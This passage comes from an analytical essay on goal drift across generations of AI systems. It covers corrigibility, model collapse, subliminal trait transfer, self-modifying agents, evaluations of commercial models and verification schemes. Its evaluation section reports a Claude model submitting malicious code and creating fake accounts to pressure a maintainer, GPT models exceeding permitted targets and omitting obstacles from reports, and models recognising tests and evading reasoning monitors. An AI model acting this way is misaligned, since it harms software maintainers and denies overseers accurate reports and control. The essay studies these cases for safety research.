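which is always below ten. The chain never drifts, although every handoff introduces a new error and all the errors may point the same way. However, if each builder removes only 9% of the inherited error, the limit rises to 11.1 units, and drift can happen at the 25th handoff. A single jump of ten units would also defeat the correction.

Christiano concludes that we can think of failures as separate events, large enough to knock a system out of the basin, and needn't worry about every slight change. This supports treating drift as a yes-or-no matter. He admits that his argument isn't formal and that some small changes to a mind would destroy corrigibility. Corrigibility learned in training could also fail in unfamiliar situations, so he doesn't consider it adequate protection against such failures. He also excludes agents that accept correction only because it currently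 serves their own long-term goals, since even a slight difference between those goals and the overseer's could make the two adversaries.

The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that the basin exists. An AI's thinking can change in an enormous number of ways as it learns, and the basin holds only if something corrects every harmful kind of change. He thinks this becomes less plausible as the number of kinds grows. If people could measure corrigibility perfectly, training could preserve it, but they can't measure what motivated an action. So the AI would have to monitor itself, and learning could weaken that monitoring, its desire to stay corrigible, or its understanding of corrigibility.

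Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to do whatever its supervisor wants. It learns how much she loves her best friend, and comes to care about the friend too. It then decides to always obey the supervisor unless she tries to hurt the friend. The exception seems harmless and might never come up, but the AI is no longer fully corrigible, and from its new point of view it has no reason to change back.

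Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that a long list of conditions isn't necessarily unlikely to hold. Otherwise, one could "disprove" that 1 + 1 = 2 by listing every other number that 1 + 1 must not equal. The conditions for corrigibility might all hold for a single reason, because an intelligent system that wants to stay corrigible would avoid changes that threaten its corrigibility. The arithmetic is the same as for a shared flaw. If a thousand independent conditions each have a 99.9% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 37%, but if one cause decides them all, it is 99.9%.

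Byrnes accepts that a single argument could cover every case, as it does for addition, but he doesn't think anyone has found one for corrigibility. He considers keeping any goal stable during learning an unsolved problem. I think he is right that wanting to keep a goal isn't enough. This shows that the pull toward the intended goals may fail, but it doesn't show how often.

### When repair runs out

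Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, accepts that developers can find and fix many faults but argues that they will run out of visible faults too soon. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix leaks and bad handling there, but the customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. More lake tests won't help unless the builders understand how the ocean differs from the lake.

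For AI, his equivalent of the storm is a system that has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Some goals might appear only then. The AI couldn't reliably warn its developers, because it too would be guessing about how it would change. If the developers trained away each bad behavior they noticed, they might fix the cause, or they might only teach the system to pass the tests, which would hide the evidence.

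For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the training method has a flaw that does nothing for 29 handoffs, then is certain to cause drift at the 30th, when the systems become capable enough. After 29 clean handoffs, Laplace's rule gives a 3.2% chance of drift at the next one. The true chance is still 20%, because the clean record was equally likely with or without the flaw.

Gillen concludes that reaching advanced AI by this kind of trial and error is almost certain to fail. His argument for a serious risk is stronger than his argument for near-certainty, which rests on his own rough count of the faults that could pass every test. He acknowledges that deliberately searching for such faults could make him overestimate the risk.

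Little experimental evidence exists to settle the dispute. Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, partly because he expected an almost corrigible AI to help people make it more corrigible. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him, essentially no empirical work has followed, and there are no benchmarks or training runs that test the idea.

### Several agents checking one another

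Other AIs might notice drift that an AI can't be trusted to notice in itself. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant granted that an agent might always have some minimum chance per year of going wrong, but asked why it couldn't split into several agents with roughly uncorrelated failures. Each would control part of the resources, and if one went wrong, the others could contain it. The participant compared this to a democracy, where one person going crazy does much less damage than a crazy dictator would.

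Suppose five agents each have a 1% chance of drifting at a handoff, and as long as most of them haven't drifted, they can repair or replace those that have. The group then fails only if three or more drift at the same handoff. If they drift independently, the chance of this is about one in 100,000, a thousand times lower than for a single agent. Over 500 handoffs, the total risk is about 0.5%.

But if each handoff also has a 0.1% chance of introducing a flaw that affects all five, the group's chance of failure rises to about 0.1%, a hundred times higher, and the total risk over 500 handoffs is 40%. Adding more agents would hardly reduce it. Failures that share a cause therefore raise the total risk for a group of agents that are supposed to check one another, even though they lower it for a single chain when the average risk per handoff is fixed.

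The other participant in the discussion doubted that the agents' failures would stay uncorrelated. One agent might hijack another, and the boundaries between them might not hold because they would all run code on connected machines. An agent that gained more resources than the others might also become too strong for them to contain. Copies of one model would be a particularly bad choice for such a group, since they would all share any flaw in the original.

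### Goals that shift by degrees

A yes-or-no threshold can hide a gradual shift. In the earlier example, drift means being ten units from the intended goals. If we now assume that each handoff moves the goals exactly one unit, toward or away from some rival goal with equal chance, and that nobody corrects the errors, the mean number of handoffs until drift is 100, the same as with a constant 1% chance. But drift is impossible at the first nine handoffs, and the chance at the tenth is only 0.2%. Later the chance averages about 1.2% per handoff, because the goals may already be close to the threshold.

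If every error points the same way, perhaps because all the builders share a bias, drift is certain at the tenth handoff. So with errors of the same size, drift might happen after ten handoffs, after a hundred on average, or never, depending on whether the errors point the same way and whether anyone corrects them. Nine handoffs without drift would be consistent with all three cases.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) analyzes gradual worsening mathematically. In its model, an agent chooses at every step both an action and the policy, or decision rule, to use at the next step. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and values later rewards less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous step's, and the discounted rewards add up to at most 1/(1 − γ),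 or 100.

Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that the ability to modify itself does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best possible result by up to a small amount, ε. They prove that the loss of future value, as judged at step t by the original goals, can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1)

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The reason is that a loss δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ from the point of view of the first step. The agent's total shortfall from that point of view is at most ε, so δ can grow as fast as the discounting shrinks it.

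For example, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a loss of one unit 500 steps later counts as less than 0.007 units now, which is within the agent's tolerance, so the agent could adopt a policy that leads to it. The largest possible loss doubles about every 69 steps, and after about 917 steps the agent could lose everything. With γ = 0.9, this takes only about 66 steps.

The result is very different for an agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly inaccurate knowledge. If it misjudges the reward at each step by up to 0.01, with γ = 0.99, it can lose at most 2 units out of 100, and this limit is the same at the thousandth step as at the first. The agent always chooses what is best according to its slightly wrong goals, so it never adopts a policy it considers worse, and the original error persists without growing. Errors in its beliefs about the world or in its discount factor don't grow either.

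These conclusions rely on strong assumptions. The agent can modify itself in any way at any time, its goals don't penalize modification itself, and nobody can correct it. The exponential growth comes from the discounting, and its rate falls to zero as γ approaches 1. Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case, in which the agent makes the most damaging mistakes its tolerance allows, and they don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. Still, no real builder is a perfect optimizer, and the reassuring part of the result holds only for perfect optimizers. A company that cares mostly about its next product could make similar mistakes, accepting a change whose harm appears many generations later.

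The AI researcher Ben Goertzel offers a more hopeful argument. He imagines an AI whose goal includes improving that goal in the spirit of the original. Each version passes on the same instruction, producing a series of goals. Goertzel worries that small errors could add up to something totally different, but he sketches a mathematical way to measure the distance between goals. By that measure, the series might converge, so that each late version would be almost the same as the next. He compares this to drawing a fractal snowflake in stages, where the first few stages look quite different from one another but the changes are tiny by the hundredth.

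The argument is tentative, and Goertzel takes only limited comfort from it. Even if the late versions barely change, they might have settled far from where the series began, and he knows of no reason why the early changes to human-like goals should be small. Suppose the first change moves the goals by one unit and each later change is half as large as the one before. The total movement is at most two units, but the first change alone accounts for one of them.

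Goals can also drift arbitrarily far even if successive goals become almost identical. This happens when the changes all point the same way and shrink only as fast as the harmonic schedule. Unless some changes cancel out, the total movement stays limited only if their sizes have a finite sum.

### Too gloomy or too hopeful?

For a single chain, the simple sum overstates the total risk if it treats handoffs as independent when they share an unknown rate of drift. It also overstates the risk if later generations can repair drift before it does serious harm. In the example where one drift in ten is permanent, repair reduces the total risk over 500 handoffs from 99% to 38%.

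The calculation underestimates the risk if it applies a rate from early handoffs to later systems, where a hidden flaw could appear. Adding the 20% chance of a flaw that appears at the 30th handoff raises the risk from 38% to about 50%. The calculation also underestimates the risk if it multiplies together the failure rates of safeguards that miss the same problems. Treating drift as yes-or-no can make the estimate too high or too low, because small changes may be corrected before they matter or may add up unnoticed. Underestimates are harder to catch, because a hidden flaw and a slow shift in goals can both leave a clean record until the handoff at which drift occurs.

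## What has been measured about drift from one AI generation to the next?

Nobody has measured the drift probability for a real chain of AI systems. Measuring it would require many handoffs in which an AI built its successor, and a reliable way to tell whether each successor still had the intended goals. The existing studies follow errors or traits down chains of small models, test agents that modify themselves, or compare successive versions of commercial models. A few suggest something about the trend, but none gives a value for p_n.

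Most of these studies report how often a model misbehaves, which, like Clark's 99.9%, is not the chance that its goals have drifted. If one builder trained 100 successors and each misbehaved in 1% of conversations, the chance of drift could be close to zero or close to 100%, because occasional mistakes can look the same as wrong goals that rarely affect behavior. Testing one successor in more conversations measures its misbehavior rate more precisely, but it provides only one sample for estimating how often successors drift.

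### Errors that build up in training data

The early experiments on chains of models measured quality, not goals. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues described how models get worse with every generation when each one learns from data that the previous model generated. Researchers call this effect model collapse.

In many of these experiments, researchers discarded the old data at each step. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of keeping it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

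They explain the difference with a chain of linear regressions. Let w* be the true coefficients and w_n the coefficients of the nth model. Model n−1 labels a new batch of data for model n, and random noise in the labels causes an error e_n. The new batch by itself would therefore give w_(n−1) + e_n. (The first model learns from real data, so w_0 is w*.)

If the developer discards the old data, every error carries over in full:

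w_n = w* + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n

If the developer keeps it, the old batches together still give w_(n−1), and the new batch makes up only 1/n of the total. The new model is then

w_n = w_(n−1) + e_n/n

The errors are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up. If the old data is kept, generation n adds 1/n² times the expected squared error that the first generation did, so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645) times the first model's expected squared error. If the old data is discarded, the total after n generations is n times the first model's expected squared error.

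Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe an intermediate case where developers discard the old data but generate n times as much new data for generation n. Each generation then adds an error roughly proportional to 1/n, so the total grows like the logarithm of n. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | Old data discarded | Discarded, but new sets keep growing | Old data kept |
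|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 7.5 | 1.64 |

The columns follow the constant, harmonic and 1/n² schedules, with squared error instead of probability. For AI handoffs, this suggests that each successor should learn its goals partly from the original human sources, not only from its builder's output.

But the bound depends on the errors being independent. If every generation made the same error e, the nth model would be off by e times the harmonic sum, which grows without limit. Keeping the original data would slow the drift from a bias that all the builders share, but would not stop it.

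The bound also held less well outside language. In a chain of image models, the error still rose slowly when the researchers kept all the data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which adding new real data in each round prevents collapse. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a chain that accumulates synthetic data still ends with a worse model than training on real data alone would produce.

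None of this measures goals. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, point out that a collapse in the variety of a model's output is not necessarily a safety failure. A model could write repetitive stories and still have the goals its developers intended.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Work on subliminal learning is closer to the question, because it tests whether a model can pass on a trait that nobody can see in the training data. In the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a teacher model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers delete any sequence that contains anything other than numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student often becomes fond of cats too. The effect is most consistent when both models come from the same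 original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), although the trait can also pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

Those experiments covered a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the chain to ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to prefer owls. Each copy wrote 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed the filter. That student then wrote the numbers for the next student, and so on. The researchers tested every generation with 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal.

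The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated model did not mention owls in any of its 300 answers.

In this chain, most of the behavior resulting from the owl preference disappeared within ten handoffs. That is slow if the preference stands for a hidden flaw, but a large loss if it stands for a goal that the developers wanted to preserve.

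Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction that training had moved the teachers. This signal lasted better than the behavior and was still at 57.5% of the teacher's level in the tenth generation. After the first step, it faded roughly as k^(−0.11), where k is the generation. The chance of surviving without drift falls in the same way under a harmonic schedule with an 11% chance of drift at the first handoff. The signal shrinks by about 7% each time the chain doubles in length, and if the pattern continued, 45% of the teacher's level would remain after 100 generations. But the signal measures how much of the trait each model has, not what share of chains have lost it. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the signal would fade to nothing or level off.

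Their other main result shows that a behavioral test can miss a trait in a successor. Qwen models come with a default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. When the researchers removed it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, so a behavioral test would have wrongly suggested that the trait was gone. The internal signal was still positive for every question. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's internal shift to the untreated model, again with no system prompt, the untreated model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers.

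It is unclear how far these results extend to real handoffs. Vo and colleagues started two of the three chains from teachers they had picked because most of the teachers' output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that all mentioned owls every time, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A chain whose teacher mostly wrote text instead of numbers transmitted nothing.

The effect also depends on the training method. All of these chains used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is strongest when the added set is of medium size and disappears when the whole model is trained. Context matters to the effect too. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9%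 without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

A frontier developer that trains a successor from scratch might therefore pass on little through this channel, but the successor could still learn the builder's traits from text in which they are visible.

### Traits that fade and traits that grow

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied those more obvious channels. The researchers gave small open models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and general misalignment, and then trained each new model on the previous one's answers or documents. Another AI model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if it scored at least 15 points above its starting level in any cycle from the fourth on.

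The traits mostly stayed the same or faded, and with enough data some lasted for at least 20 cycles. Traits were amplified in 12 of 270 trials with documents, and this amplification was fragile. A model that started from 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious over time, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When traits did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one model ended up answering mostly in emojis.

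Twelve out of 270, or 4.4%, is a share of whole runs rather than a probability of drift per handoff, and the researchers chose the settings to explore when amplification occurs. Every run also began with a model that already had the trait, so the figure does not measure how often a sound model produces a flawed successor.

In preference training, by contrast, where a model learns to favor one answer over another, traits reliably grew when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original model. The experiment's design caused part of this growth, because the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so training rewarded whatever distinguished the two. Roe and colleagues intended this setup to represent users who consistently prefer newer models' answers.

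The difference between continuing and restarting could matter in a fast takeoff. Daily updates to one model resemble continuing, while a series of models trained from scratch is closer to restarting. The two kinds of chain could therefore differ in how drift changes over time, as well as in the number of handoffs.

### Agents that modify themselves

Some agents improve with experience by training on tasks they set themselves or by keeping notes on what worked. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether this makes them less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and saved the strategies it had learned, with no change to the model's weights. With those strategies available, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests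 that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

If the refusal rate fell by the same proportion in each round, that proportion was about 18%. But Shao and colleagues give only the rates before the first round and after the last, so the whole drop could have come in the first round.

The better evidence for a trend is their experiment with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The models trained for 200 steps by inventing coding problems and learning from solving them, and the researchers tested the models' safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually during training, with no sign that the process corrected itself.

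These results suggest that safe behavior can weaken as a side effect of learning something else. They don't show that this is inevitable, because the training rewarded only success at coding, and a developer could include safety in the training too. The tests also measured refusals rather than goals. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests is more dangerous, but it may still have the same goal of completing whatever task a user sets.

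*SAHOO*, from March 2026, defines a Goal Drift Index that compares a model's current answer to a task with its first answer. Differences in meaning make up 38% of the index, differences in the statistical distribution of answers 29%, format 21% and vocabulary 12%.

The experiment ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering, for up to 20 cycles each. Scores improved by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The mean index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in each area, below the limit of 0.44. The model broke none of the rules set for coding and mathematics, but it committed 170 violations in the truthfulness tasks, just over half of which were fabrications.

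Despite its name, the index measures changes in answers, not goals. An answer that doubles in length gets the maximum score for length, and improving a program can also raise the index because a better program usually has to differ from the one it replaces. A model with the wrong goals could keep the index low by answering ordinary questions as before. Each cycle also gave the same model a new prompt, with no retraining described, so the experiment did not test a handoff from one model to a successor.

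The low average is also less reassuring than it looks, because the procedure stops a run whose index passes the limit, and nobody ran the tasks without the safeguards for comparison. *SAHOO* even gives two convergence rates, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the same 173 of 189 tasks. (The second is the correct percentage.)

The wider literature has a similar gap. In their survey, Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus more on capability gains than on whether the systems still obey their constraints and accept intervention.

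### Successive versions of commercial models

Successive commercial models are the closest thing to a real chain of AI handoffs, and they have not drifted in a consistent direction. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four model families by how often harmful requests succeeded. Between the two phases of testing, the success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Within the GPT family, the rate rose by 18% for requests that included images but fell by 4% for text-only requests.

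*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured the values that models express, from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and across several generations of Qwen and Llama. In all three families, the values shifted and became more tightly clustered in later releases. Expressed values are close to goals, but developers change their training deliberately, so the shift may be intentional. Measuring drift would require comparing each model with its developer's intentions rather than with the previous model.

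OpenAI has made that kind of comparison, at least for particular behaviors. In one test, it gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the targets it has permission to touch. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that, without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

The next update had more mixed results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

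Tests of Claude produced a similar result. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested.

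### Why awareness of testing weakens the trend

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Suppose it recognizes a share a of tests and never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at a rate m in the rest. The measured rate is then

(1 − a) × m

Suppose an old model and a new one each misbehave in 10% of the situations they take to be real, and never in tests they recognize. If the old model recognizes 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehavior is 8%. If the new one recognizes 80%, its measured rate is 2%. The measured rate has fallen by three quarters, although both models are equally likely to misbehave when they think a situation is real. Even if the new model's rate in those situations had doubled to 20%, its measured rate would be only 4%, half the old model's.

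The institute's finding could therefore mean that newer Claude models are safer, that they are better at recognizing tests, or some of each. The same problem affects OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

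A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting only the tests in which it gave no sign of suspicion may not solve the problem. The news site Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated much more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though Astra puts less of its reasoning into words, so the true increase in awareness may be larger. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

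The tests are still useful, because a high rate of misbehavior is bad news, especially from a model that suspects it is being watched. But a falling rate is weak evidence that the probability of drift is falling when models' awareness of being watched is rising over the same generations.

### Who is directing the handoffs?

AI systems write much of the code and do some of the alignment research, but people still direct these handoffs. They choose the training data, decide which behaviors to test, and can retrain or hold back a model that does badly. Published results therefore describe models that developers were willing to release after trying to fix the problems they found.

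The fall from 48% to zero is an example. OpenAI designed that test using lessons from an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it was looking for a kind of failure it already knew about. The improvement may show how well people can correct a known fault between one model and the next. In an automated chain, the drift probability would depend on whether the AI systems building each new model noticed such faults and corrected them as the developers would have wanted.

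## How could the chance of drift be lowered, and could tests show that it had been?

People correct many of the faults they find in one commercial model before releasing the next. In an automated chain, something other than people would have to lower the chance of drift. A participant in a LessWrong discussion about self-modifying AI pointed out that successive failure chances of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on would add up to less than 2%. Another asked why the chances would fall like that, since it seemed to require a great deal of outside help, and thought it implausible that enough would arrive in time. Developers could try to lower the chance through redundant checks, mathematical proof, or alignment research done by the AI systems themselves.

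### Redundant checkers

Suppose several checkers vote on whether a successor still has the intended goals, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| Checkers | Error of the majority if all errors are independent | Error if there is also a 0.1% chance that all are wrong together |
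|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.96% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 0.37% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 0.13% |

Each extra pair of independent checkers cuts the error to about a third. If each handoff had two more checkers than the one before, the error would therefore fall roughly geometrically while the number of checkers per handoff grew only linearly. But as with agents that check one another, shared errors limit the gain. In this example they keep the error from falling below 0.1%, and adding checkers beyond about 11 hardly helps. Even different models might share errors if they learned from the same data.

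John von Neumann worked out much of the theory in 1956, in a paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. He allowed for the possibility that the part which takes the vote also fails. If it fails with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, then its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε = 1% and η = 10%, the chance that the output is wrong is 3.7%. Voting again on three such outputs lowers it to 1.4%, but further rounds never get it below 1.03%, because the last voting component still fails 1% of the time. If ε is above 1/6, repeated voting makes the output no better than a coin toss. To avoid depending on one last component, von Neumann carried each signal on a large bundle of lines and never reduced it to a single line. In an AI handoff, a single system that counted the votes and released the successor would be the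 same kind of weak point.

Christiano applied a similar idea to AI in a 2016 post on what he called reliability amplification. He was considering how to combine many decisions by weak agents into one decision by a stronger system. If each weak decision has a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision spoils the result, combining ten gives about a 10% chance of failure. Repeating the process makes failure likely even if the initial chance was tiny. Reliability amplification would counteract this by combining agents in a way that makes failures rarer.

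Majority voting could lower the chance of drift. If a single agent has a 1% chance of making a bad decision, and three agents make each of the ten decisions independently, the chance that a majority is wrong about any one decision is 0.03%, and the chance that the combined result is bad is 0.3%. This falls to about 0.03% after a second round and about 0.0002% after a third, which is faster than geometric decline. However, each round needs 30 times as many decisions as the one before, so three rounds need 27,000. The agents also have to be fairly reliable. If each decision has a 5% chance of being bad, the combined result has a 7% chance, and further rounds increase it.

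Voting is easiest when a question has one right answer. Three sound designs for a successor could all differ, so the agents would have to vote on narrower questions, such as whether a particular change affects the successor's goals.

### Copying a goal and carrying it over

Redundancy works extremely well for digital copies. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve even complex values for an extremely long time, partly because digital error correction can keep information intact. Suppose a billion-bit file describes a goal, and each bit of each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the copies are next compared. With majority voting among three copies, the chance of any uncorrected error in the file is about 0.3%, and with five copies it is about one in a hundred million.

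This protects a chain in which every generation runs the same program with the same goal file, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of giving that goal to a new kind of system. A present-day model's goals are spread through its weights. A successor with a different design can't simply use those weights, so the developer has to train the goals into it again. Even if a written goal is perfectly preserved, a successor with new concepts and options might interpret it differently.

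A developer could keep the original model, protect it from any change with error correction, and use it to judge each successor. But the judge would fall further behind the systems it was judging, and it would make the same mistakes every time.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave another reason why errors in goals are hard to correct. If an AI has a false belief, some of its predictions fail, and the parts of the system that still work properly can detect the error. But if a tenth of its goals change, the rest of the system gets no evidence from the world that anything is wrong. Comparing copies can reveal such a change as long as the format stays the same. If the format changes, somebody has to decide which differences matter.

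### Proof

Research on tiling agents asks when an agent can justifiably approve a successor similar to itself, which can then approve another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft paper on the subject, based on research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Their aim in using something like proof was to avoid a significant new chance of catastrophic failure at every self-modification, not to achieve absolute safety.

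If the axioms are true, everything validly proved from them is also true, whether the chain contains one proof or a billion. With proofs, the risk therefore doesn't accumulate across handoffs, because all the handoffs share a single possible flaw in the axioms. If there is a 5% chance that the axioms are wrong in a way that causes drift, and there is no other source of risk, the total risk is at most 5% for a chain of any length.

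Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most direct version of this plan. Suppose a builder wants to approve any successor that acts only on what it can prove from the builder's own axioms. The builder must then prove that whatever follows from those axioms is true. Löb's theorem implies that a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

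A builder can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker system of axioms, but then every generation has to be weaker than the last, so a chain that starts 50 levels up can make only 50 such handoffs. The 2013 draft found technical ways around the obstacle, but its abstract describes them as only a partial solution. The draft also left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide to modify itself. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extended an earlier proof that some agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment.

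*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers agents that reason with probabilities, for which Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. It says that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the second in certain ways, the first would not prefer to. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later versions in this sense.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to everything it might observe. They assume that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same expected value as one that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, which leaves no later decision-maker to trust.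 A real builder can't work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do.

They also prove a theorem for an agent that chooses one action at a time. For this they must assume that the agent can't get stuck with choices that each look best individually but are bad together. They call this "bold and unjustifiable", since it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. A third theorem replaces this assumption with more detailed ones.

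*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, tries to weaken the assumptions of the third theorem. An agent that settles for less than perfect choices can check one of the conditions itself instead of assuming it. If the agent insists on the best possible result, it has to explore its environment, which could be dangerous in a chain of handoffs if exploring means trying a self-modification that nobody can reverse.

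Even a complete theory of this kind would leave several sources of drift. Trust, as Demski and colleagues define it, depends on the agent's own beliefs, which could be wrong. The makers could specify the wrong goal, and successors proven to keep that goal would keep the mistake too. Nobody can yet state precisely what a present-day trained model's goals are, and until somebody can, faster theorem proving won't help show that those goals will survive a handoff. The 2013 announcement itself calls the draft's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work."

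### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems can already find ways to reduce some failures that people know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open model. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

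Each method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untreated model and a perfect result. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

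For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea for each of the seven failures the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each AI result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

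Their last experiment is closer to a handoff. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus, with the full training, closed 72%. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested, which was sensible because such awareness can greatly distort results.

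Repeating this success at every handoff would not be enough to make the risk fall. If each builder closed 65% of the gap in its successor, 35% would remain every time, and unless the original gap also shrank, the risk would stay constant. To halve the remainder at each handoff, the builders would have to close 65%, then 82.5%, then 91.25% and so on. (These are again rates of misbehavior on tests, not drift probabilities.)

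The method also wouldn't work for failures that nobody can measure, since the agents would have no score to improve. Some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others might appear only after days of work. If testing one method took five days instead of half an hour, a search of the same size would take 240 times as long. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

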